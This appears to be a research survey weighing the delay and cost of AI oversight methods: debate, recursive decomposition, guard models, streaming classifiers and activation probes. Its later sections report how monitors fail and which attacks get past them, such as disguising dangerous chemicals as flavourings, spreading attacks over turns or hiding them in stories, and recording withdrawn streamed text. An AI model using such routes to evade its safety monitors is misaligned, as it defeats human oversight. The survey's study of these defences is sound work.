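The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers.

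Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. With the lengths and speeds from the earlier example, a critique and a verdict take 11 seconds, compared with 15.25 seconds for two simultaneous rounds.

The critique needed to come after the answer. On the programming tasks, a second adviser who worked independently of the first did not close the gap with debate. Waiting for the answer adds a delay that two independent advisers avoid by writing at the same time. In this experiment, the critique was worth that delay, but the later dependent steps were not worth theirs.

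Shortening the judge's verdict is a riskier way to save time. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the correct verdicts given by the judge in the gpt-oss pair. Without a critic, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of them. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A one-word verdict would leave even less room for checking.

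These results cover only five pairs of models and tasks with answers that a computer can verify. Other evidence is less favourable to short debates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) paired model judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When a very small model argued with a much stronger one, the final decision's accuracy was about 0.3 higher than after the first round, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs from the same family, or pairs of top models, gained between 0.005 and 0.05. The experimenters call the result only suggestive because they did not save the judges' raw replies, and their software substituted a default verdict whenever it could not read a reply. The small models may also have copied the stronger ones, which would not require an argument.

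People may benefit from debate more consistently than weak models do, but they are also slower judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's judgements improved. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

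### Debate among models that answer together

Developers also use "debate" for a different method, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. There is no separate judge, and the majority answer usually wins. This method is meant to improve the answer, not to supervise a stronger system.

*When Order Matters* (2026) used four rounds for groups of three models, after a pilot with 50 difficult science questions. Most of the gain in accuracy came between the first and fourth rounds, and later rounds added little. But *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that a majority vote without discussion gives most of the benefit. The models can vote at the same time, so voting takes about as long as the slowest single answer.

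Discussion can also remove useful disagreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) followed a panel of model judges through several rounds of debate. The first round raised the share of unanimous decisions from 55.4 to 95.3 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. After that round, the panel's wrong decisions were unanimous too, so a supervisor could no longer use a split vote as a warning. Most of the increase in agreement didn't depend on arguments. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them anyone else's view produced 79.6 percent of it, and showing them only the others' verdicts brought the total to 91.5 percent.

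These results are a reason for supervisors to collect independent verdicts before any discussion. They do not show that adversarial debate before a separate judge is useless, because debaters in that setting try to win rather than agree.

### Delay, training and uneven accuracy

A three-round debate in which the debaters take turns takes about three times the ten-second latency budget for typed chat and is far too slow for spoken conversation. Running one before each of an agent's 300 actions would add about 2 hours and 40 minutes. This delay would be enough to keep this version out of many live products, but that doesn't mean it is the reason developers leave it out.

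If tokens were free but no faster, a chat developer would probably still not use debate, because each reply would be held for 32 seconds. If debate were instant at today's price, its output would add 9.2 cents to the 2 cents for a 500-token reply. Some developers would pay that for medical or legal advice. But on the evidence from Elasky and colleagues, they would get about the same accuracy from one critique and a verdict, which cost 3.2 cents to write, so they would probably not use debate in this case either. Even a free and instant three-round debate would have little advantage over a single critique, so neither price nor delay fully explains its absence.

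Delay is a better explanation for leaving out the single critique. The critique would delay a chat reply by about 11 seconds, slightly more than the latency budget. If it were instant, many developers might accept the price. Accuracy is still an obstacle, because the critique did not improve it for two of the five model pairs.

Another explanation for the absence of live debate in chat services is that debate was originally proposed as a training method. Irving and colleagues wrote that a trained system can stop at step 2 of the protocol, once it has given its answer, so users never wait for a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, also uses debate for training. Under this plan, a chat service would run without live debate even if debate took no time.

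In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the debate running when the system is in use, while some other proponents would end it with training. No person judges the deployed debate, and the system accepts the output of one debater, Alice, unless the other, Bob, points out a flaw. Users would then wait for Bob on every request, so more rounds would make the product slower.

OpenAI's check on GPT-6 Astra's replies uses a safety reasoner with no opponent, which fits all three explanations. After-the-fact review would be a better test because the verdict can be allowed to take hours. If developers used multi-round debate there but not in live checks, delay would be the most likely reason, but if they preferred a single critic even there, the weak evidence for rebuttals would be a better explanation.

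## Recursive decomposition of questions

Recursive decomposition follows every branch of a question, whereas a debate follows only one line of argument, chosen by the debaters. Decomposition therefore usually needs many more model calls, but most of them can run at the same time if the sub-questions don't depend on one another.

### Amplification, HCH and factored cognition

Suppose a city has to choose between two public transport designs. An adviser could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. These questions are still hard, so the adviser splits them again. The cost question, for example, becomes questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. The adviser stops splitting once one person or one model call can answer each question.

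*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a way to train a model on tasks that people can't judge directly. A person receives a question and asks copies of the current model, X, sub-questions. Together, the person and the copies can answer slightly harder questions than X can alone, so X learns to imitate their answers. The person then works with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats.

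Christiano had earlier described an idealised version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if they could consult the same machine. In effect, the person consults a copy, who consults another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a standard for what counts as a considered answer, and nobody could run it in full.

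Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to test whether people can break up difficult thinking in this way, a question it called factored cognition. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes a scenario in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 copies of yourself to help. Each copy also experiences 15 minutes but works so fast that you get its answers immediately. This assumption removes the delay from delegation. At normal speed, each level of delegation could add another 15 minutes.

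A May 2018 talk, also titled *Factored Cognition*, addresses the delay. A person with helpers is slower than a person alone, and the slowdown adds up over repeated amplification. The talk proposes distillation, which means training one fast model to give the answers the whole group would give. It even allows decompositions that would take exponential time, because nobody plans to run them in full.

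Christiano and colleagues likewise run only one level of splitting for each training question, and discard the decomposition after training. They note that the copies of X, the model being trained, can run one after another instead of in parallel. The delay is acceptable in training because no user is waiting. Once trained, X can answer in a single call.

Distillation saves time, but the supervisor can no longer inspect the intermediate steps. The trained model may also solve a problem quite differently from how the person split it up. A supervisor who wants to check each step of a live answer still has to run the tree.

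### A tree of 106 calls

Suppose every question splits into four smaller questions, for three levels. It takes one call to split a question, one to answer each of the smallest questions, and one to combine each group of four answers. Each call takes 5 seconds.

| Step | Calls | Time if siblings run together | Time if every call runs in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the original question | 1 | 5 s | 5 s |
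| Split 4 sub-questions | 4 | 5 s | 20 s |
| Split 16 sub-questions | 16 | 5 s | 80 s |
| Answer 64 smallest questions | 64 | 5 s | 320 s |
| Combine into 16 answers | 16 | 5 s | 80 s |
| Combine into 4 answers | 4 | 5 s | 20 s |
| Combine into the final answer | 1 | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 106 | 35 s | 530 s |

Siblings are sub-questions from the same level of the tree. When they run together, the critical path has only seven calls: three splits, one answer and three combinations. With b sub-questions per split and d levels of splitting, the two counts are

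total calls = bᵈ + 2·(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1)

calls on the critical path = 2d + 1

The price depends on the total number of calls. If the first token takes half a second and the rest arrive at 80 tokens per second, a 5-second call produces 360 tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price, the output of all 106 calls costs about $1.53, whether the tree takes 35 seconds or 530.

| Sub-questions per split | Levels | Calls | Output price | Siblings together | All calls in turn |
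|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 106 | $1.53 | 35 s | 530 s |
| 8 | 3 | 658 | $9.48 | 35 s | 3,290 s |
| 4 | 4 | 426 | $6.13 | 45 s | 2,130 s |
| 2 | 6 | 190 | $2.74 | 65 s | 950 s |

Doubling the number of sub-questions per split makes the tree use about six times as much compute, but it takes no longer if enough machines are free. The trees in the top and bottom rows both answer 64 of the smallest questions, but the bottom one takes almost twice as long because it splits each question into only two.

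A developer can also reduce the number of calls by storing the answers to repeated sub-questions. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a construction in which this reduces the growth in calls from doubly exponential to singly exponential. Storing answers saves both money and time when calls run one after another, but mainly money when sibling calls run in parallel, because the repeated questions would often have run at the same time anyway.

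### Sub-questions that have to wait

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) includes the question of how many cells are in an adult frog of the species *Paedophryne amauensis*. The two volumes needed for the answer are independent, so one call can estimate the volume of the frog while another estimates the volume of a cell. A third call then divides the first number by the second.

Another of Ought's questions is where the river that originates in Shannon Pot ends. A program has to identify the river before it can find where it ends, so it can't answer these two sub-questions in parallel.

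A failed branch can also cause delay. Suppose the question is why the protagonist of a novel crashed a car, and the sub-questions ask about alcohol, ice and faulty brakes. If the answer to all three is no, someone has to think of a new split, perhaps one that asks whether the crash was deliberate. A wider first split might have included that question, but it would have required more calls.

The delay depends on where in the tree the problem occurs. The times below are for the 106-call tree, with all other siblings running in parallel.

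| What happens | Calls | Critical path | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has to wait | 106 | 7 | 35 s |
| The smallest questions in each group must run in turn | 106 | 10 | 50 s |
| One top-level sub-question needs another's answer | 106 | 12 | 60 s |
| All four top-level sub-questions must run in turn | 106 | 22 | 110 s |
| One lowest-level split fails and needs replacing | 112 | 10 | 50 s |
| The top-level split fails at the final combination | 212 | 14 | 70 s |

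When one subquestion depends on the answer to another, the tree takes longer to finish but requires no extra work, while a failed split adds both time and work. Dependence near the top of the tree causes the most delay because whole branches have to wait. For hard problems, the *Factored Cognition* talk recommends first asking which approach to take and then asking for the result of taking it. These two questions can't be answered in parallel, but a better approach may well be worth the wait.

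One of the toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used for training shows how much dependence between steps can matter. The task gives the model a permutation of up to 64 items, a rule that sends each item to a place in the list, and asks where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. To apply the rule 32 times, their method applies it 16 times and then 16 more times to the result. Running the whole tree of sub-questions would take 32 look-ups in a row.

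In the other task, the model sums a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0?????, where each question mark can be 0 or 1. The method splits the pattern by filling in one question mark at a time. This also takes 32 look-ups, but they can all run at once.

The chain in the permutation task is long partly because of how the task was split. Pointer jumping doubles the reach of every look-up at each step, so it would need only five consecutive steps of 64 look-ups each. That makes 320 look-ups, ten times the original 32, in less than a sixth of the steps.

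### Ought's experiments with short shifts

Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online experiments with 7 to 10 people each. In six of them, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each participant saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer its question or ask sub-questions for others to work on. A scheduler made sure participants resolved sub-questions before the parent question.

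Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours through recursive decomposition. Participants therefore finished only a few of the questions they attempted, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought later added "oracles", people with full background information who answered the less interesting sub-questions directly, which removed whole branches of sub-questions.

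A shortage of people can explain only part of such a delay. If each of the 106 calls in the worked example were a 90-second shift, one person would need 2 hours and 39 minutes. Eight people would need 24 minutes. Even with unlimited people, the seven shifts on the critical path would take 10.5 minutes, slightly longer than one person needed for an SAT question.

Ought also tried a relay without a tree, in which programmers worked on a mathematical puzzle one after another for ten minutes each. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles in about 47 hours of work and solved four. This is weak evidence against dividing work into short shifts, because some participants might not have solved the puzzles alone either.

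In 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging an answer instead of the work of producing it. Two experts read a music review and gave competing answers to a question about it, with one of them trying to mislead the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question started a new contest with a different judge.

One of these trees was still unfinished after more than two months. Participants had asked 42 sub-questions and worked on 195 assignments, shared among 22 people. That is about three assignments a day, so most of the two months was probably spent waiting. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path and concede the rest. This makes the method similar to debate, and like debate it depends on the experts choosing the right path.

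Ought (2020) avoided most of the waiting by having experts write out a complete argument before any judge saw it. The experiment used 49 trees of claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. Judges rated each step without seeing the others, so in principle they could rate all the steps at once. If they found any step unconvincing, the whole claim counted as false.

Cutting the delay did not make the results reliable. With cut-offs chosen afterwards to keep false acceptances low, accuracy was 55 percent for claims without evidence, 65 percent for claims with quotes and 69 percent for claims with sub-claims and quotes. For the deepest trees, three other cut-offs gave accuracies between 55 and 67 percent. Judges often disagreed about the same step, and they overlooked missing evidence.

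### Book summaries and designed decompositions

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covers the book. Three levels of combining summaries were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

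Using a program to make the splits saves time as well as money. In the worked example, it would reduce the number of calls from 106 to 85 and the time from 35 seconds to 20.

The book summaries were slow for a different reason. A passage from late in a novel may make little sense alone, so the model also read earlier summaries from the same level. Suppose a book has 144 passages in 12 groups of 12, and each summary takes 5 seconds. If the summaries within each level were independent, they could run in parallel, and the three levels would take 15 seconds. But if each summary needs the one before it, 146 summaries must run in sequence, which takes about 12 minutes. In early tests, the extra context helped the model, so running each level in parallel might well have made the summaries worse.

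About 5 percent of the model's book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, and many left out important details. The aim was to help people supervise a model on a task too long to check directly. A labeller could judge a summary of summaries without reading the novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

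*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) applies decomposition to questions about science. A developer starts with a trivial decomposition, compares its answers with reference answers, looks for the step that failed, refines that step and tries again. Much of the search for a good decomposition happens before any user asks a question. This suits a product that handles one kind of question, but a general chat service can't prepare a decomposition for everything its users might ask.

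### Recursive Language Models

In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides for itself how to split the prompt. The system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment, and the main model at first receives only basic information about it, such as its length and opening. The main model writes code to search the prompt, cut it into pieces and call another model on each piece, and one line of this code can start thousands of calls. The main model then reads a short extract of the output, writes more code and continues until it has an answer.

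The method works on prompts of more than ten million tokens, and recursion helps most when the answer depends on nearly all of the text. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 on a test that requires comparing almost every pair of entries in a list. The table compares that test with CodeQA, a set of questions about code repositories. At depth 0 the main model can't call other models, at depth 1 it can, and at greater depths those models can make calls of their own.

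| Maximum recursion depth | GPT-5 on pairs | Average cost | Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | $0.69 | 66.0 | $0.18 |
| 1 | 58.0 | $0.33 | 56.0 | $0.92 |
| 2 | 65.5 | $0.33 | 54.0 | $1.88 |
| 3 | 76.0 | $0.39 | 44.0 | $1.65 |

These are two of the clearest cases, and most other results changed less regularly with depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline to errors in the code it writes, which spread to deeper calls. GPT-5 made fewer of these errors.

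In their implementation, all model calls are "blocking / sequential", so the program waits for each one to finish before starting the next. They report widely varying run times and warn that these depend on the machines, the service's latency and whether calls overlap. They expect that asynchronous sub-calls, which don't hold up the program, could make the method much faster, but leave them to future work because of the added complexity.

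Much of the delay comes from running sub-calls one at a time, an implementation choice that the method doesn't require. Suppose the main model takes ten turns of 5 seconds each, and in one of them starts 100 independent sub-calls that also take 5 seconds each. The run takes 550 seconds if the sub-calls run one at a time and 55 seconds if they run in parallel. The main model's ten turns must still run in sequence because each depends on the output of the previous turn's code.

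Better decisions by the main model can also save time without any parallelism. A small Qwen model trained on 1,000 examples of recursive work ran more than three times faster as a recursive model than the untrained version, mainly because it made fewer mistakes. The median recursive run with GPT-5 was cheaper than a plain call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average cost. Such runs matter more for delay than for price, because a company can average its costs over many users, while a user with a slow run has to wait for it to finish.

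Later research has not settled on parallel sub-calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a stack of sub-problems in which only the top one is active, so sub-calls run one at a time. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a parallel tree. The model tags independent parts of its own answer, and the software generates them simultaneously. When the model writes a synchronisation tag, generation of the main text pauses until all the parts are finished. However, this parallelism is within a single response rather than across separate calls with their own prompts. Some multi-agent products already run split tasks in parallel.

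### When a tree is faster than a single chain

Decomposing a hard question into a shallow tree of calls may take less time than a single call to a reasoning model, which produces a long chain of tokens. In the 35 seconds that the 106-call tree takes, one call at the same speed could write about 2,760 tokens, so the tree is faster if the single call needs more than that. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra took about 200 seconds to begin its answer, almost six times as long as the tree. At the default setting it took about 6 seconds, so the tree would be much slower.

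A tree of calls can be faster than a single call on a long document, even when the answer is short. At the rate Epoch AI measured, GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 18 seconds to read 850,000 tokens, and writing a 360-token verdict takes another 4.5 seconds. If a program cuts the text into 17 pieces of 50,000 tokens, parallel calls can read and judge them in about 5.7 seconds, and one more call can combine the results in 5 seconds. This reduces the total wait from 22.5 seconds to 10.7.

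The tree keeps this advantage only if the parts are fairly independent and splitting the question does not require most of the work of answering it. The calls also need to take similar amounts of time, since each combining step waits for the slowest answer in its group. Suppose each of the 64 smallest questions has a 5 percent chance of taking 20 seconds instead of 5. The chance that at least one is slow is 96 percent, so the tree will usually take 50 seconds instead of 35.

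The tree must also give an answer at least as good as the single chain's, which requires the model to find a good way to split the problem. The evidence that trees meet this standard is mixed. The research group EleutherAI reports a major improvement when GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems in smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on problems with many interdependent parts. It solved 38.7 percent alone, 50.6 percent as a recursive model, and 65.6 percent with hints about how to split the problems. But without the hints, its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent on the mathematics problems and from 40.4 to 11.0 percent on computer science.

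### Errors and price as rival explanations

Errors tend to grow with the total number of calls, not with the length of the critical path, so running sibling calls in parallel does not reduce them. If each call in the 106-call tree is right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, the final answer is right only 34 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per call, it is right 90 percent of the time. These estimates are pessimistic because a later call may catch an earlier mistake, but Christiano and colleagues did find that accuracy fell slightly with each level because a correct answer needed several correct sub-answers.

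A developer can reduce errors without adding much delay by asking each question three times in parallel and taking the majority answer. In the example with 99 percent accuracy, this would raise the chance of a correct final answer to about 97 percent and triple the price. The calculation assumes that the three answers have independent errors, which is optimistic when they come from the same model. Voting is also difficult when the output is a set of subquestions or a long summary.

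Either the delay or the price alone would make the 106-call tree impractical for ordinary chat. Users would wait 35 seconds, well beyond a ten-second budget, and generating the tree's output would cost $1.53, compared with 2 cents for a normal 500-token reply. Some developers might pay that for a difficult legal question, but few would for a recipe. Running the tree before each of an agent's 300 actions would add almost three hours and about $460 in total.

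Price is an easier obstacle to remove than delay. Zhang and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls, and their average costs with GPT-5 at recursion depth 1 ranged from 11 to 99 cents. As tokens get cheaper, more chat developers could afford decomposed answers, but their users still would not wait for them. Delay matters less in background research, where a 35-second tree easily fits a budget of several minutes. If a developer doesn't use decomposition for background research, unreliable splits and compounding errors are more likely reasons than delay.

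## Checks that hold back text until it is judged

A guard model takes only one call, and its verdict is often a few tokens long, so it adds far less sequential depth than a debate or a tree of sub-questions. It can still make a chat product feel slow, mostly because the main model has to finish the text before the guard can judge it.

### Checking the prompt, the reply or both

A guard on the prompt can stop a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, before the main model runs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* adds that blocking a request early saves the cost of answering it. A guard on the reply can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. Some products check only the prompt or only the reply, and some guards can score both in a single call.

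The prompt is complete before the main model starts, so the guard can check it while the main model begins its answer. A check on the complete reply can't start until the main model has finished writing.

Suppose the main model takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and another 7.5 seconds to write 600 tokens at 80 tokens per second. The table compares a guard that needs 0.3 seconds with one that reasons for 5.5 seconds. In every row with a check, the product shows no text until the guard has approved it.

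| Check | First text, 0.3 s guard | Last text, 0.3 s guard | First text, 5.5 s guard | Last text, 5.5 s guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 s | 8.0 s | 0.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Prompt, alongside the main model | 0.5 s | 8.0 s | 5.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Prompt, before the main model starts | 0.8 s | 8.3 s | 6.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Complete reply | 8.3 s | 8.3 s | 13.5 s | 13.5 s |

Checking the complete reply with the fast guard delays the first text by 7.8 seconds, of which the guard's own work takes only 0.3. Even an instant guard would leave the user looking at an empty screen for 8 seconds, so speeding up the guard can't solve the problem, whatever tokens cost.

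A developer can shorten the wait by checking the reply in pieces. If the fast guard checks after every 100 tokens, the first piece appears after about 2 seconds instead of 8.3. But unless the guard can reuse earlier work, it has to reread the earlier text for context at each check, so it reads 100 + 200 + ... + 600 = 2,100 tokens over the whole reply instead of 600. With 32-token pieces, it would read about 6,100.

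### How long guard models take

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis compared fifteen models as prompt guards. They included Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and four NVIDIA models. To measure latency, the firm sent each model the same 450 prompts, 150 from each of three public test sets, one request at a time. It scored accuracy on 7,232 prompts with F1:

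F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags. A guard that catches 90 of 100 unsafe prompts and also flags 30 safe ones has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82.

The test's design favours low latencies. It timed every guard except OpenAI's hosted moderation service on the machine that hosted it, so those times exclude network delay and competition from other customers' requests. The test also covered only prompts, so it doesn't measure the time a product spends waiting for the model's reply before checking it.

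NVIDIA partnered with Artificial Analysis on the benchmark and had a commercial interest in the results. It makes the guard models and the B200 chips that the self-hosted models ran on, and NVIDIA (2026) markets its Groq 3 LPX hardware as a way to cut the latency of models that make security decisions about agents. Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently, and its three test sets are public.

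Other measurements show how strongly the delay depends on how much the guard writes. Wizwand's *Agentic Safety Moderation on AgentHazard*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists average times to first token and per output token. Assuming the unit is seconds, they give these totals:

| Guard | Tokens written | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 3 | 0.12 s |
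| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4 billion weights | 13 | 0.27 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8 billion weights | 358 | 5.5 s |

AgentDoG has a tenth as many weights as Llama Guard 3 but takes more than forty times as long, because it writes much more before it finishes. The extra time may have been worthwhile, since 76 attacks succeeded with AgentDoG, compared with 109 with either of the fast guards or with no guard. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

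General-purpose models are also slow when used as guards. Wizwand's *Guardrail evaluation on Representative guardrail task ~1250 tokens* lists 0.15 seconds for Luna-2, a guard with 3 billion weights, and 2.8 seconds for GPT-4.1 mini, 6.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.9 for Gemini 3 Pro at a low reasoning setting. These figures are second-hand, but small differences in method can't explain a gap this large.

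### The same guard with reasoning on and off

The best way to measure the benefit of the extra seconds is to run one model with reasoning on and off. NVIDIA sells guards that allow this, and its *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* describes "reasoning off" as the low-latency mode. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports a newer guard's scores on two sets of tests that require it to apply a policy written for a particular use.

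| Policy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Arabic language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The average is 0.85 with or without reasoning. Reasoning helped a lot with the game developer's policy and hurt even more with the film producer's, so anyone using the guard would have to test it on their own policy. NVIDIA's sample code allows the guard up to 100 output tokens with reasoning off and 500 with it on. At 80 tokens per second, reaching those limits takes 1.25 and 6.25 seconds.

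*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) challenges the common belief that a guard decides better if it reasons first. A classifier with 395 million weights that outputs only a label reached an average F1 of 82.9, about the same as a much larger reasoning guard, with roughly a hundredth of the computation. It also caught far more unsafe content than the reasoning guard when both had to keep false alarms very low. But it reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the 600-token reply in the example would not fit.

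A larger guard isn't necessarily better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guards on 79,331 samples, and a Qwen guard with only 4 billion weights had the highest recall, 84 percent. However, recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a guard that flags everything would score 100 percent.

Reasoning may still be useful for checking text, and Na suggests that current tests may be too easy to show the benefit. But the scores published so far give a chat developer little reason to add five seconds to every reply.

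### Classifying each token as it streams

A streaming classifier scores the reply while the main model is still writing it. The user sees text almost at once, and the product stops the reply if the score crosses a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system built at Anthropic. One classifier screens the prompt, and another scores the reply after every token. The researchers trained the second classifier to predict from each partial reply whether the complete reply would be harmful.

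The system refused more than 95 percent of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. It used 23.7 percent more compute and raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues listed preserving the time to first token and the ability to stream among their requirements, so limiting delay is a documented reason for scoring every token rather than the finished reply. Saving compute can't explain the choice, since scoring every token takes at least as much computation as reading the finished reply once.

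Streaming removes the guarantee that the user sees no harmful text. During testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. At 80 tokens per second, that is 1.6 seconds of text. One tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field, until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error.

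A classifier that works correctly can still detect harm late. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, compares two versions of the team's guard classifier. Qwen3Guard-Gen checks the finished reply, while Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies every token as safe, controversial or unsafe.

| Weights | F1 on English replies, finished reply | F1 on English replies, streaming |
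|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 |

Streaming lowers scores by two to three points here, about as much as switching to a smaller guard does. In 86 percent of 813 harmful replies, the streaming version first flagged a token in the sentence where human annotators thought the harm began. When the text included a reasoning model's working, the guard caught the harm within 128 tokens in only about 67 percent of cases.

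Training such a guard requires knowing where in a reply the harm starts. The Qwen team cut off each harmful reply after every token and had several models continue it. A token counted as the start of the harm if at least 85 percent of the continuations from that point were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text so far to be unsafe. Without that second test, a harmless opening could count as unsafe only because the models tended to continue it in harmful ways.

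False alarms also accumulate over a long reply. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if a streaming guard triggers at any point, and a product that stops at the first flag does the same. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the guard would cut off about 0.6 percent of harmless 600-token replies. To limit false alarms, Qwen3Guard-Stream raises a flag only after two consecutive suspicious tokens.

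### Probes that read the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The main model produces these activations anyway, so the probe needs no second language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

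Their paper follows up on the work of Sharma and colleagues because attacks had got past the older classifiers. Some attackers told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that didn't have access to the prompt. The new "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and the reply together. Because it took a lot of compute to run, the researchers put checks that use less compute in front of it.

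| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The counts of serious jailbreaks are too small to rank the last three systems, but the saving in compute is clear. In the final version, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier, and the verdict on those exchanges combines both scores.

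The fortyfold saving in compute over the exchange classifier is weak evidence about waiting time, because that classifier already ran while the reply streamed. Anthropic's researchers kept the streaming design after this saving, which fits the view that delay, rather than compute, rules out holding back the finished reply.

Probes take little compute but lose some accuracy, and the loss depends on the kind of attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the same prompts.

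| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, short harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, hidden in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is about as good as the language model on plain requests and better on very long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it misses twice as many attacks that unfold over a conversation or are hidden in a story, and a determined attacker would choose those. The good result on long prompts depends on the probe's design. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks in long prompts, because the harmful passage was such a small part of the text.

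Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the language model only when the probe's result was unclear. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error are wide. If the language model took 3 seconds, 92 percent of users would not notice the check. The others would probably include many security professionals, whose harmless questions look most like attacks.

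Kramár and colleagues tested only checks on the prompt. The evidence on whether a probe can stop a reply partway through comes from Anthropic's system.

### Withdrawing text

A product can also show the reply as it streams and delete it if it fails a slower check. In the 600-token example, the fast guard finishes after 8.3 seconds, when a person reading about 10 tokens per second would have read roughly 80 tokens. Deletion would keep most of the reply from a casual reader, but not from someone who records the stream with a program, as a person looking for weapon instructions could easily do.

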